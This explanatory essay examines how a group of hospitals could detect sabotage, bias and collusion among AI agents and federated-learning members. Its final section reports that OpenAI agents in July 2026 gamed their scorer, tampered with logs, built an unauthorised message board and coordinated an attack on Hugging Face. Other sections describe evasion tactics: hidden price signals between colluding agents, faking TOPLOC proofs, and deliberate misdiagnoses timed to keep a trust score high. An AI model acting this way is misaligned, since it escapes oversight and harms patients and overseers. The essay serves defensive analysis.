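When members declare their interests, the group can interpret their advice more accurately. Suppose an unbiased agent recommends referral for 90% of the patients who need it and 10% of those who don't. Its recommendation multiplies the odds that a patient needs referral by nine. The heart clinic's agent recommends referral for 95% of those who need it and 30% of those who don't, so its recommendation multiplies the odds by only about three. But when the clinic's agent advises against referral, it divides the odds by 14, compared with nine for the unbiased agent. The group would lose useful evidence if it barred the clinic from giving opinions on hearts.

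With enough confirmed cases, the group could measure this bias itself, but a declaration lets it allow for the bias from the start. An owner can lie in its declaration, but a contract can set a penalty for that specific false statement.

Separate scores for each topic would keep the clinic's bias about hearts from damaging its reputation on rashes, and would let the children's hospital build a record on children. But each score would rest on fewer cases. If each topic needs its own test of about 39 seeded questions, eight topics will need about 312.

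Payments would be fairer if the group compared each report with similar members' reports rather than with the overall average. A large network could compare one children's hospital with another, but a group of five members may include only one children's hospital.

Protecting a minority is difficult because any influence the group guarantees to an honest outlier is also available to a saboteur posing as one. The bound follows from this, but it applies only to methods that produce a single model for everyone. The hospitals could instead train a common model with a strict filter, then let each member train its own copy further on its own patients. The children's hospital would get a model that suits children, and a saboteur in its place would spoil only its own copy. But the other four hospitals' models would still have learned little from the children's hospital. If one of them had a child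 as a patient, it could send the case to the children's hospital's copy, but it would then be relying on that hospital alone.

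## Can contributions be checked without being revealed?

Most of the detectors described so far need someone to read the agents' messages or compare the members' updates. Members often have good reasons to refuse. The law may forbid a hospital from sharing patients' records, so outsiders cannot check whether its labels are right or how many cases it has. A company may treat its agent's prompt as a trade secret, but it could also use a hidden prompt to make the agent favour its own products.

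Logs of agents' messages contain private information of both kinds. Ko and colleagues imagine a secret price signal in which every purchase order looks normal on its own. The pattern appears only if someone compares one firm's prices with the other firm's stock levels, but contracts or regulations may prevent the firms from sharing those logs.

A curious recipient can sometimes reconstruct training records from changes to a model's weights, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. If the hospitals hide these changes as well as their records, the server can no longer see which hospital's update is unusual.

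### Adding up hidden numbers

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate the total of the members' updates without seeing any single update. Bonawitz and colleagues published the first practical version in 2017. Each pair of members agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so, as *OLYMPIA* (2023) explains, the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. With the members numbered in order, the message from member $i$ is

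$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j<i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} \pmod p,$$

where $x_i$ is its update and $m_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with member $j$. The final term means that all calculations wrap around at $p$, as the hours do on a clock.

Suppose three hospitals each send an update consisting of one number, and honest updates are about 10. A's update is 10, B's is 11, and C sends an absurd 900. The masks are 412 for A and B, 730 for A and C, and 382 for B and C. With $p$ set to 1,000:

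- A sends 10 − 412 − 730 = −1,132, which wraps around to 868.
- B sends 11 + 412 − 382 = 41.
- C sends 900 + 730 + 382 = 2,012, which wraps around to 12.

The three messages add up to 921, which is also the sum of 10, 11 and 900. The server can see that something is wrong, because three honest updates would add up to about 30. But C's message is the one that looks normal. If the mask shared by A and C had been 620 instead of 730, the same three messages would have meant that A sent 900 and C sent 10. Without the masks, the server cannot tell whether A or C sent 900. If C had sent 20 instead of 900, the total would have been 41, and the server might not have noticed anything.

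The median and Krum cannot help here because they need the individual updates. The server could instead test the combined model on known cases, but *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that the server may not have suitable data. The server could also recalculate the total without C and subtract the result from the original total. This would show that C sent 900, but the same method would also reveal an honest member's update.

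A larger network can add bucketing, the random grouping described in the last section. If 25 hospitals form five groups, the server can calculate one total for each group and take the median of the five. The server learns which group the saboteur is in, but not which member it is. A network of only five hospitals is too small to hide individual contributions this way.

A member may also lose its connection before sending its message, leaving its partners' masks in the total. Members give one another pieces of their secrets in advance so that those who remain can help the server remove the leftover masks. But if C was only slow, the server could remove C's masks and then read its update when it arrived. To prevent this, each member adds a second mask of its own. According to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), the remaining members help remove the shared masks of those who dropped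 out and the individual masks of those who stayed, so no member loses both.

The overhead matters more for phones than for hospitals, because five hospitals need ten shared masks, while 1,000 phones need 499,500. *DisAgg* (2026) reports that the server's overhead in the original method grows with the square of the number of members, $n$. In a later version, each member shares masks with only a few others, and the overhead grows in proportion to $n \log n$.

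### How noise shelters an attacker

Each member can partly hide its update by adding random noise before sending it. The usual standard is differential privacy, which requires that adding, removing or changing one patient's record hardly affects the probability of any message the hospital might send. Apart from a small allowance for rare failures, that probability can change by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy and needs more noise.

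Suppose honest hospitals send updates close to 1.0, differing by about 0.1, and an attacker sends 2.0. Without noise, the attacker is easy to spot. If each honest hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of honest updates will also exceed 2.0. A filter strict enough to reject the attacker would reject those too.

Watching for longer does not necessarily make an attacker easier to catch. Averaging over 100 rounds makes the random noise ten times smaller while leaving a constant bias unchanged, but every round also reveals a little more about the same patients. In the training method that Allouah and colleagues analyse, keeping the same overall level of privacy for 100 times as many rounds eventually requires noise ten times as large in each round, which cancels the benefit of averaging.

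Allouah and colleagues prove how much accuracy this costs. In their setting, up to $f$ of the $n$ members are bad, fewer than half, and the server follows the rules but may try to learn about members' data. Each member has $m$ records, the model has $d$ weights, and $G^2$ limits how much honest members' gradients differ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the final model's loss must exceed the best possible loss by at least

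$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{fG^2}{n}$$

in the worst case. The first term is the cost of privacy alone. The last is the cost of tolerating bad members whose updates could pass for honest differences, as in the bound by Karimireddy and colleagues. The middle term is the extra cost of wanting both. It has the same form as the last because $1/(\varepsilon m)^2$ is roughly the variance of the noise in any one direction, and an attacker can hide in noise just as it can in honest differences. If every hospital had ten times as many records, the first two terms would shrink by a factor of 100, but the last would stay the same.

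For large models, the middle term is small compared with the first, which is $d/f$ times as large. With a million weights and one attacker, the term for privacy alone is a million times the term for the interaction. Allouah and colleagues achieve this guarantee with a new aggregation rule, which compares every possible set of $n-f$ members and averages the updates from the set where they are least spread out. There are only five sets to compare with five members and one attacker, but about 460 billion with 71 members and ten attackers. The median is much quicker to calculate, but the best guarantee they cite for it has an extra factor of $d$ in the middle term.

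The conflict also depends on who needs protection from whom. If the hospitals trust the server with their raw updates and only want to protect patients from people who see the final model, the server can filter the updates before adding noise. Allouah and colleagues cite research showing that privacy and robustness then help each other, since both limit how far a small part of the data can change the result.

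### Checking what stays hidden

A hospital can prove something about its update without revealing the update itself. It first makes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope because nobody else can read the number inside and the hospital cannot change it later. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement about the number is true without revealing anything else.

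A range proof shows that the hidden number lies within agreed limits. Suppose the limits are 0 and 15. Four binary digits can represent any number in that range, so each hospital commits to four digits, proves that each is 0 or 1, and proves that together they represent its update. C cannot do this for 900, so the most it can send is 15, which would raise the average of the three updates to 12.

The proof does not show that an update came from training, honest or otherwise. An honest update of 16 would also fail, so a range proof has the same weakness as clipping in that it limits honest members with unusual updates as well as saboteurs. The proof also takes more work for larger models, whose updates may contain millions of numbers.

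Secure hardware can support more complicated rules. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program inside, which the hospitals check before sending anything. The enclave could then apply a median or Krum to the individual updates and release only the result. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a brain-tumour study covering 71 sites, in which the aggregator ran in an enclave on an Intel chip but calculated only a plain weighted average.

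An enclave is one way to build the trusted server that removes the conflict between privacy and robustness. The hospitals then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the server's operator, and researchers have extracted secrets from several such chips, including Intel's. The signed statement also does not verify the quality of the input data.

A hospital can keep its whole log private until there is a dispute. Each evening, it sends the other members a short digital fingerprint of that day's log. If a diagnosis later turns out to be wrong, an arbitrator can ask for the relevant entries and check them against the fingerprint. If the fingerprints are suitably arranged, the arbitrator can check one entry out of a million using about 20 extra fingerprints from the hospital, without seeing the other entries.

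This proves that nobody has changed the log since that evening, but not that it was true or complete when the hospital wrote it. If agents sign their messages, the recipient's copy can expose a message missing from the log, but nobody else has a copy of what an agent did internally. Somebody also has to suspect a problem before an arbitrator can open anything, and in the price signal example, the firms might never have a reason to ask.

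### Did the machine run the agreed model?

Suppose the hospitals test an open model, approve it, and pay an outside company to run it. The company could save money by using a smaller model, or add instructions to the prompt that favour a particular drug. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect either change.

The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Once every 32 tokens, the company records the 128 largest of these numbers and their positions, and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. The checker runs the agreed model on the same prompt and answer and compares its own 128 largest numbers with the company's. This is much faster than producing the answer, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once.

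The numbers need not match exactly, because different processors round them differently. Computers store each number as a power of two (the exponent) and a more precise remainder. TOPLOC rejects a proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remainders are too far apart. In tests on different processors and software, no more than 28 exponents differed in honest runs. At least 67 differed when Ong and colleagues secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model.

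They report perfect accuracy, but they chose the limits after looking at results from some of the same tests, so the figure is somewhat flattering. Still, the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. They also compared the costs with those of two 2024 methods, using Llama 2 13B:

| | zkLLM | SVIP | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to create the proof, per token | 986 seconds | 1.7 ms | 0.26 ms |
| Time to check | 803 seconds | 5.6 ms | 81 ms |
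| Size of the proof, per token | 11 MB | 20 KB | 8 bytes |
| Altered runs wrongly accepted | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Honest runs wrongly rejected | 0% (100% if rounding varies between runs) | 4.4% | 0% |

zkLLM uses zero-knowledge proofs. At these speeds, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days. Newer versions may be faster, but they would have to be faster by many orders of magnitude to be useful for an urgent diagnosis. SVIP checks answers quickly, but needs a separate detector trained for each model.

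TOPLOC gains efficiency by giving up secrecy. The checker needs the model's weights, the full prompt and the answer, so a hospital cannot use it to prove something about a secret model or a patient's record without showing the checker that model or record. It suits an open model running on somebody else's computers. For a secret model, the group would need an auditor whom the owner trusts with the weights.

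TOPLOC also doesn't prove that the agreed model generated the answer. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a company could write the answer with a cheaper model and then run the agreed model over the finished text to create a valid proof. A saboteur could presumably do the same with a false diagnosis written by hand. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers around the world. Because of this weakness, its training system separately checks the data itself and how those computers selected the tokens.

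Small changes to a model or prompt are also harder to detect, and a backdoor that affects one rare tumour might need only a small change. An honest company could also fail the check. A user might search for unusual prompts that make the company's proof fail, and a rival could use this method to get the company excluded.

INTELLECT-2 reports that checking answers can be up to 100 times faster than producing them. Checkers can save more time by testing only a random sample, with valid work rewarded and invalid work penalised. If they test one answer in ten, a cheater loses on average when the penalty is more than nine times the gain. This may deter a company that wants to save money, but a saboteur targeting a single patient would have a 90% chance of escaping the check.

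Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the machine did the agreed calculation. If the approved model misses a certain tumour, an honest run will miss it too and still produce a valid proof. A company that used a better model would fail the check even if its diagnosis was right. But the proof can make a trust score more reliable by showing that the same model is still running. Without that proof, a record of 90% accuracy is weak evidence about today's answer, because the owner may have replaced the model.

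### How a real consortium found bad data

Pati and colleagues showed how hospitals can find poor contributions without seeing one another's records. They trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, on scans from 6,314 patients on six continents. Of the 71 sites, 49 trained the model on their own computers, 16 contributed through a public dataset, and six held their data back for testing. The model was 33% better than one trained only on the public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target.

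Each site set aside a fifth of its cases and used them to score the shared model after every round. The organisers checked these scores by hand. If a site's mistakes were bad enough to affect the overall score, the organisers could find and correct the problem during training. They found subtler problems only after training ended, by looking for sites where the model scored unusually badly.

One of these was Site 48, which had only 46 cases. Experts had to mark the outline of each tumour, and some of the site's outlines were wrong, so the shared model scored badly there even though it was improving elsewhere. The low score showed which site to investigate but not the cause, because the model would also score badly at a site with unusual patients. Finding the cause still required someone to look at some scans. Site 48 had shared a small sample of its data, and the organisers had seen similar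 mistakes in it.

A proof of computation would not have found the problem, because Site 48 could have run exactly the right program and still trained the model on bad outlines. The scoring method also depends on honesty, since each site calculates its own score and a saboteur could report a normal one.

Pati and colleagues conclude that joint training is robust to such problems, but they acknowledge that Site 48 may have done little damage because it had less than 1% of the cases. They do not know how much better the model would have been without the bad data. They also relied on sites that trusted one another and confirmed their identities through personal contact. Prevention may have mattered as much as detection. Every site received the same software and detailed instructions for marking tumours, and 96% of the sites that answered a survey called the instructions for preparing data essential.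 For future studies, they recommend automatic warnings, which could be generated on each hospital's own computers to avoid revealing more than necessary.

A more recent project on the same network reduces the need to trust sites to score their own work. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, sent 41 finished models to be tested on cases at 32 institutions. The models did well on average but much worse at some institutions, and even the top-ranked one failed badly on individual patients. A test at one or two hospitals could easily have missed this.

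The five hospitals could test one another's models in the same way. Each hospital would have to let the others run its model, but none would have to share patient records. A rival could report a false score, so the group might use the median of the other four hospitals' scores. But the children's hospital would then have its model scored by four hospitals that mostly treat adults.

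## How can a participant keep a good score and still do harm?

A trust score is based on an agent's past behaviour, but the agent's owner can change how it behaves at any time. Suppose an agent has given 50 good answers and no bad ones. Its beta score, which starts at 0.5 and rises with each good outcome, is 0.981. If it then deliberately misdiagnoses a patient, its score falls only to 0.962, which is still higher than the 0.885 of an honest agent with 45 good answers and five mistakes.

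A saboteur can also choose which cases to get wrong. An honest agent with 90% accuracy makes its mistakes on the hard cases. A more capable agent could match that record by deliberately giving one wrong answer in ten, in the cases where a wrong answer does the most damage.

Changing the formula helps only a little. If a missed cancer counts as ten bad outcomes, the betrayal lowers the score to 0.823, still far above a newcomer's. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score drops from 0.916 to 0.833, but 20 more good answers bring it back to 0.906. Discounting old outcomes more quickly makes the score fall faster after a betrayal, but it also makes the score recover faster. A low score also deters only members that plan to stay, because an owner about to leave the network loses nothing by using up its agent's reputation.

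### Treating influence as a budget

The group could instead cap the harm an agent can do at the amount of good it has already done. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises one such method, the influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami had published a year earlier. They designed it for websites that recommend books or films, where sellers pay for fake ratings.

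The system makes a prediction, and each rater's report changes it. When the truth comes out, the system calculates how much each report reduced or increased the error. If $e_i$ is the error just before a rater's report on item $i$ and $e_i'$ is the error just after it, the rater's budget for item $t$ is

$$B_t = \frac{c}{n} + \sum_{i<t} (e_i - e_i').$$

The system then limits the rater's influence on item $t$ so that the rater can do at most $B_t$ harm there. Each identity can therefore do at most $c/n$ more harm than good, so an attacker with $n$ identities can do at most $c$ more harm than good in total.

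Suppose the hospitals set $c/n$ at 0.01 and measure error as the squared distance between the predicted chance of cancer and the truth (1 or 0). The prediction for a lesion is 0.5, and a new agent wants to raise it to 0.9. If the lesion turned out to be benign, that change would increase the error by 0.56, from 0.25 to 0.81. The agent's budget is only 0.01, so it can raise the prediction only to 0.51. If the lesion is malignant, the budget almost doubles, to 0.02. After seven such successes, the budget is 0.63, which is more than 0.56, so the agent can move the prediction all the way to 0.9.

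The drawback is that the system ignores honest information in the meantime. Because the budget roughly doubles with each success, a starting budget 100 times smaller would extend the wait only from seven cases to 14. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$, and that no other method with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, because it takes many reports to tell a well-informed rater from a lucky one. For example, among 1,000 agents that guess by tossing a coin, about eight will be right seven times in a row.

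The guarantee covers only *net* harm, which is a weakness for a hospital. Once the agent has full influence, each correct report of this kind adds 0.24 to its budget, so seven of them offset three harmful ones. That may be acceptable on a website, but it would not be to the three patients. The hospitals could weight errors by their medical consequences, so that routine work on warts adds too little to the budget to offset a missed cancer.

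If pathology reports take months, an agent could also use the same budget on dozens of patients before the first report arrives, so the hospitals would have to set aside part of the budget for each open case. Another problem is that the method counts only the immediate effect of an agent's report. If one agent talked another into the wrong diagnosis during a debate, the second agent could lose some of its budget for harm the first helped cause. Resnick and Sami list such indirect attacks as an unsolved problem.

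### One party with many names

The limiter works only if the group knows $n$, the largest number of identities an attacker could have. John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which named the practice of posing as many participants, argues that a network cannot rule it out without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions such as all participants having similar computing power. Resnick and Sami show that, in their problem, a system that withstands an unlimited number of fake raters must discard everything the honest raters know.

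Fake members also defeat methods that rely on counting members. Under the one-third bound, a group of six can withstand one liar, but not one liar who holds two seats. Five licensed hospitals can easily check that each of them exists. They may find it harder to notice that three of them belong to one chain or rent their agents from the same company, in which case a single decision could change three votes.

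*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function that produces a single public score can solve this problem. A symmetric function uses only the pattern of ratings and ignores who the members are, so if two members swapped all their ratings, they would also swap scores.

The idea of the proof can be shown with five hospitals that rate one another. Suppose hospital E has a lower score than hospital A. E invents five fake hospitals and has them rate one another exactly as the real ones do. The record now contains two identical networks, so a symmetric function must give the fake A the same score as the real one. E now controls an identity that ranks level with A. The only symmetric functions that prevent this are useless ones, such as a function that gives everyone the same score.

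Asymmetric functions can resist the attack because they compute scores from a particular member's point of view. Hospital A can begin with the partners it trusts, add those its partners trust, and so on. No real hospital has vouched for the fake network, so no chain of trust reaches it and its members score zero. But each hospital then has its own scores for the others. If an aggregator needs one weight per agent, the members must agree on whose point of view to use.

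### Why newcomers have to wait

A member can also use its names one after another, which Friedman and Resnick studied in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If a cheat can freely return under a new name, it never has to keep a score lower than a newcomer's. Under the beta score, newcomers start at 0.5, so any agent that falls below 0.5 gains by registering again. A group that welcomes newcomers will therefore also readmit expelled cheats who return under new names.

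Friedman and Resnick model strangers who play a repeated game with changing partners. They prove that the players can do little better than to make newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Suppose a cheat gains 10 from a betrayal, and a newcomer earns 1 less per case than an established member. A probation of 11 cases makes the betrayal unprofitable, but every honest newcomer also loses 11.

An entry fee has a similar effect. Friedman and Resnick also suggest that an authority could give each participant one permanent name without recording who received it. Hospitals already have something close to this, since a new licence is slow and expensive to obtain. They can therefore trust a newcomer sooner than an open marketplace can.

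### What happened in an open registry

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed such an open system for agents whose owners have no previous relationship. It runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator. The standard has one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for independent checks of their work. The proposal calls for stronger checks on higher-stakes tasks, such as medical diagnosis.

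The standard went live on Ethereum, a large blockchain, in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the records from Ethereum and two other chains up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% on each chain had a valid registration file that listed a service. The feedback was in worse condition:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
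|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's average above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

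Manipulating a score costs little because the registry's own summary is a plain mean and a review costs only a transaction fee. Reviewers can enter almost any number, so one extreme value could pull the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to zero. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening a new account.

The Sybil figures are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source, which is suspicious, but a company might also have paid to set up accounts for many genuine customers. The lack of evidence for real transactions does not depend on this method. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type that agents there normally use.

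Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not establish that anyone lost money. The typical agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, so there may have been little to steal.

The designers anticipated much of this. They warn in the specification that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybils, and ask users to choose which reviewers to count. But users must find trustworthy reviewers themselves, and the services that might help them barely exist. An early draft required an agent accepting a task to authorise the client's feedback. In the deployed version, any account except those of the agent's owner or operator can leave a review. The registry of independent checks, on which a medical agent would depend most, had no confirmed deployment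 on the three chains by May.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed mean, limiting the influence of each owner rather than each account, and requiring proof of a real transaction. That proof would offer limited protection, because someone with two accounts can pay one from the other and get the money back.

### Limiting the loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the asymmetric approach to payments. Each agent sets how much money it would risk on each agent it trusts directly. It can pay a stranger only through one or more chains of such trust whose unused capacity covers the whole payment. If the honest agents together trust each of two dishonest agents with $10, they can lose at most $20, even if the dishonest agents invent 10,000 partners and claim to trust them with millions. Payments from honest agents can reach those partners only through the two $10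 links.

While a job is unfinished, the system reserves the capacity behind the payment, so a cheat cannot use the same trust twice. Good or neutral feedback releases the capacity, and bad feedback removes it permanently. The hospitals could treat influence on open cases the same way.

But permanent removal also means that a dishonest customer could buy from honest agents and leave false complaints to destroy the trust between those agents. AgentValve therefore makes customers earn the capacity they use by first paying honest agents and leaving good feedback. It also limits the length of each chain. If no chain has more than four links, an attacker that has paid honest agents $100 can destroy at most $300 of the trust between them.

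In simulated attacks on a prototype, using a network built from Ethereum transactions, losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. How well the limit works depends on how well honest agents judge whom to trust. A cheat could presumably still serve its customers well until they extended it more trust, then exploit that trust. A diagnosis also has no natural price, so the closest equivalent for the hospitals may be a limit on how many patients' treatment can depend on an agent before anyone has confirmed its work.

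### Members that work together

Members can collude without using fake names. In an example from Ko and colleagues, one firm's purchasing agent hides a signal in purchase prices that tells another firm's stock agent when to exaggerate how much it needs, which benefits an outside supplier. Neither firm's auditor sees enough to notice, so both agents could keep excellent scores.

Scores for individual agents are bad at detecting collusion because the evidence lies in the relationship between agents. The group could count how often two agents are wrong on the same case, but honest models share many errors too. If two honest agents are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are as correlated as those of the large models that Hossain and colleagues tested, they will both be wrong on about 6% of cases. Over 100 cases, a pair that colluded on two more would raise the number of shared errors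 from about six to eight, which could easily happen by chance.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, measured how much cooperation helps attackers. Groups of three honest and two malicious agents discussed exam questions for three rounds and then voted. When the malicious agents worked separately, the groups answered 35.67% of the questions correctly, averaged over three models and three sets of questions. When each malicious agent could see its ally's arguments and choose to support them or try a new one, the average fell to 30.33%. The effect varied widely. On general knowledge, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 39.25% with GPT-5 Nano, but only from 73.75% to 72% with Qwen-Plus, and with 400 questions that smaller drop could be chance.

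Their defence, STAR, has a language model check each sentence of every message. The model marks sentences as true or false, gives its confidence, and writes a correction for each false one. An agent's suspicion score is

$$\Omega = \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{false}} \rho_m,$$

where $\rho_m$ is the model's confidence about sentence $m$. If the score passes a threshold, the system adds the corrections to the agent's message and ignores the agent's final vote. Accuracy rose to about 70% under both kinds of attack, at roughly twice the computing cost.

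Most of that gain came from the corrections. Under the cooperative attack, average accuracy was 69.6% with the full method, 62.7% when the suspects kept their votes, and 42.5% when their messages went uncorrected. So the checker supplied much of the knowledge, as the judges did in earlier experiments. Luo and colleagues report that it caught more than 70% of malicious agents, but that measure doesn't count false alarms, so a checker that flagged every agent would score 100%.

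The scoring rule also favours agents that lie briefly. In one of the paper's examples, the checker marked a sentence as false with a confidence of only 0.4. An honest agent whose long explanation had three sentences marked false at that confidence would score 1.2, three times as much as an agent with a single false sentence. The method also could not detect the purchasing agents, because every sentence in their orders may be true.

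### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The largest documented case of agents acting together took place inside one company, during OpenAI's July 2026 tests of how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents set up an unauthorised message board and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack.

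The attack grew out of an attempt to get good scores. Many agents believed their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. A trust score based on that scorer's results would have risen for any agent whose cheat succeeded.

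Scoring also relies on each agent trying to keep its own score high. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Threatening to lower such an agent's score would have little effect.

OpenAI had already found agents misusing the same software system and rebuilt it in early July, cutting the agents' connection, but by 8 July they had found another way to leave messages there. Shivam reports that one agent issued about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that received work often passed parts of it on. A group that expelled only the agents doing the visible damage could have missed the one that organised much of the work.

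This case shows that many agents can go wrong together without an owner telling them to. All of them belonged to one developer, so it does not show that agents from different organisations would collude. But if three of the five hospitals rented agents from the same supplier, they could face a similar risk even if each hospital acted honestly.

The investigators could get records from a single company, OpenAI, whereas the hospitals would first have to persuade five owners to open their logs. Even so, there was far too much material for the three investigators to read in time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but wrote in their report, as quoted by Mother Jones, that they were "not confident we would have detected it". The hospitals could reduce this risk by choosing an investigating model from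 a company that supplies none of their agents.
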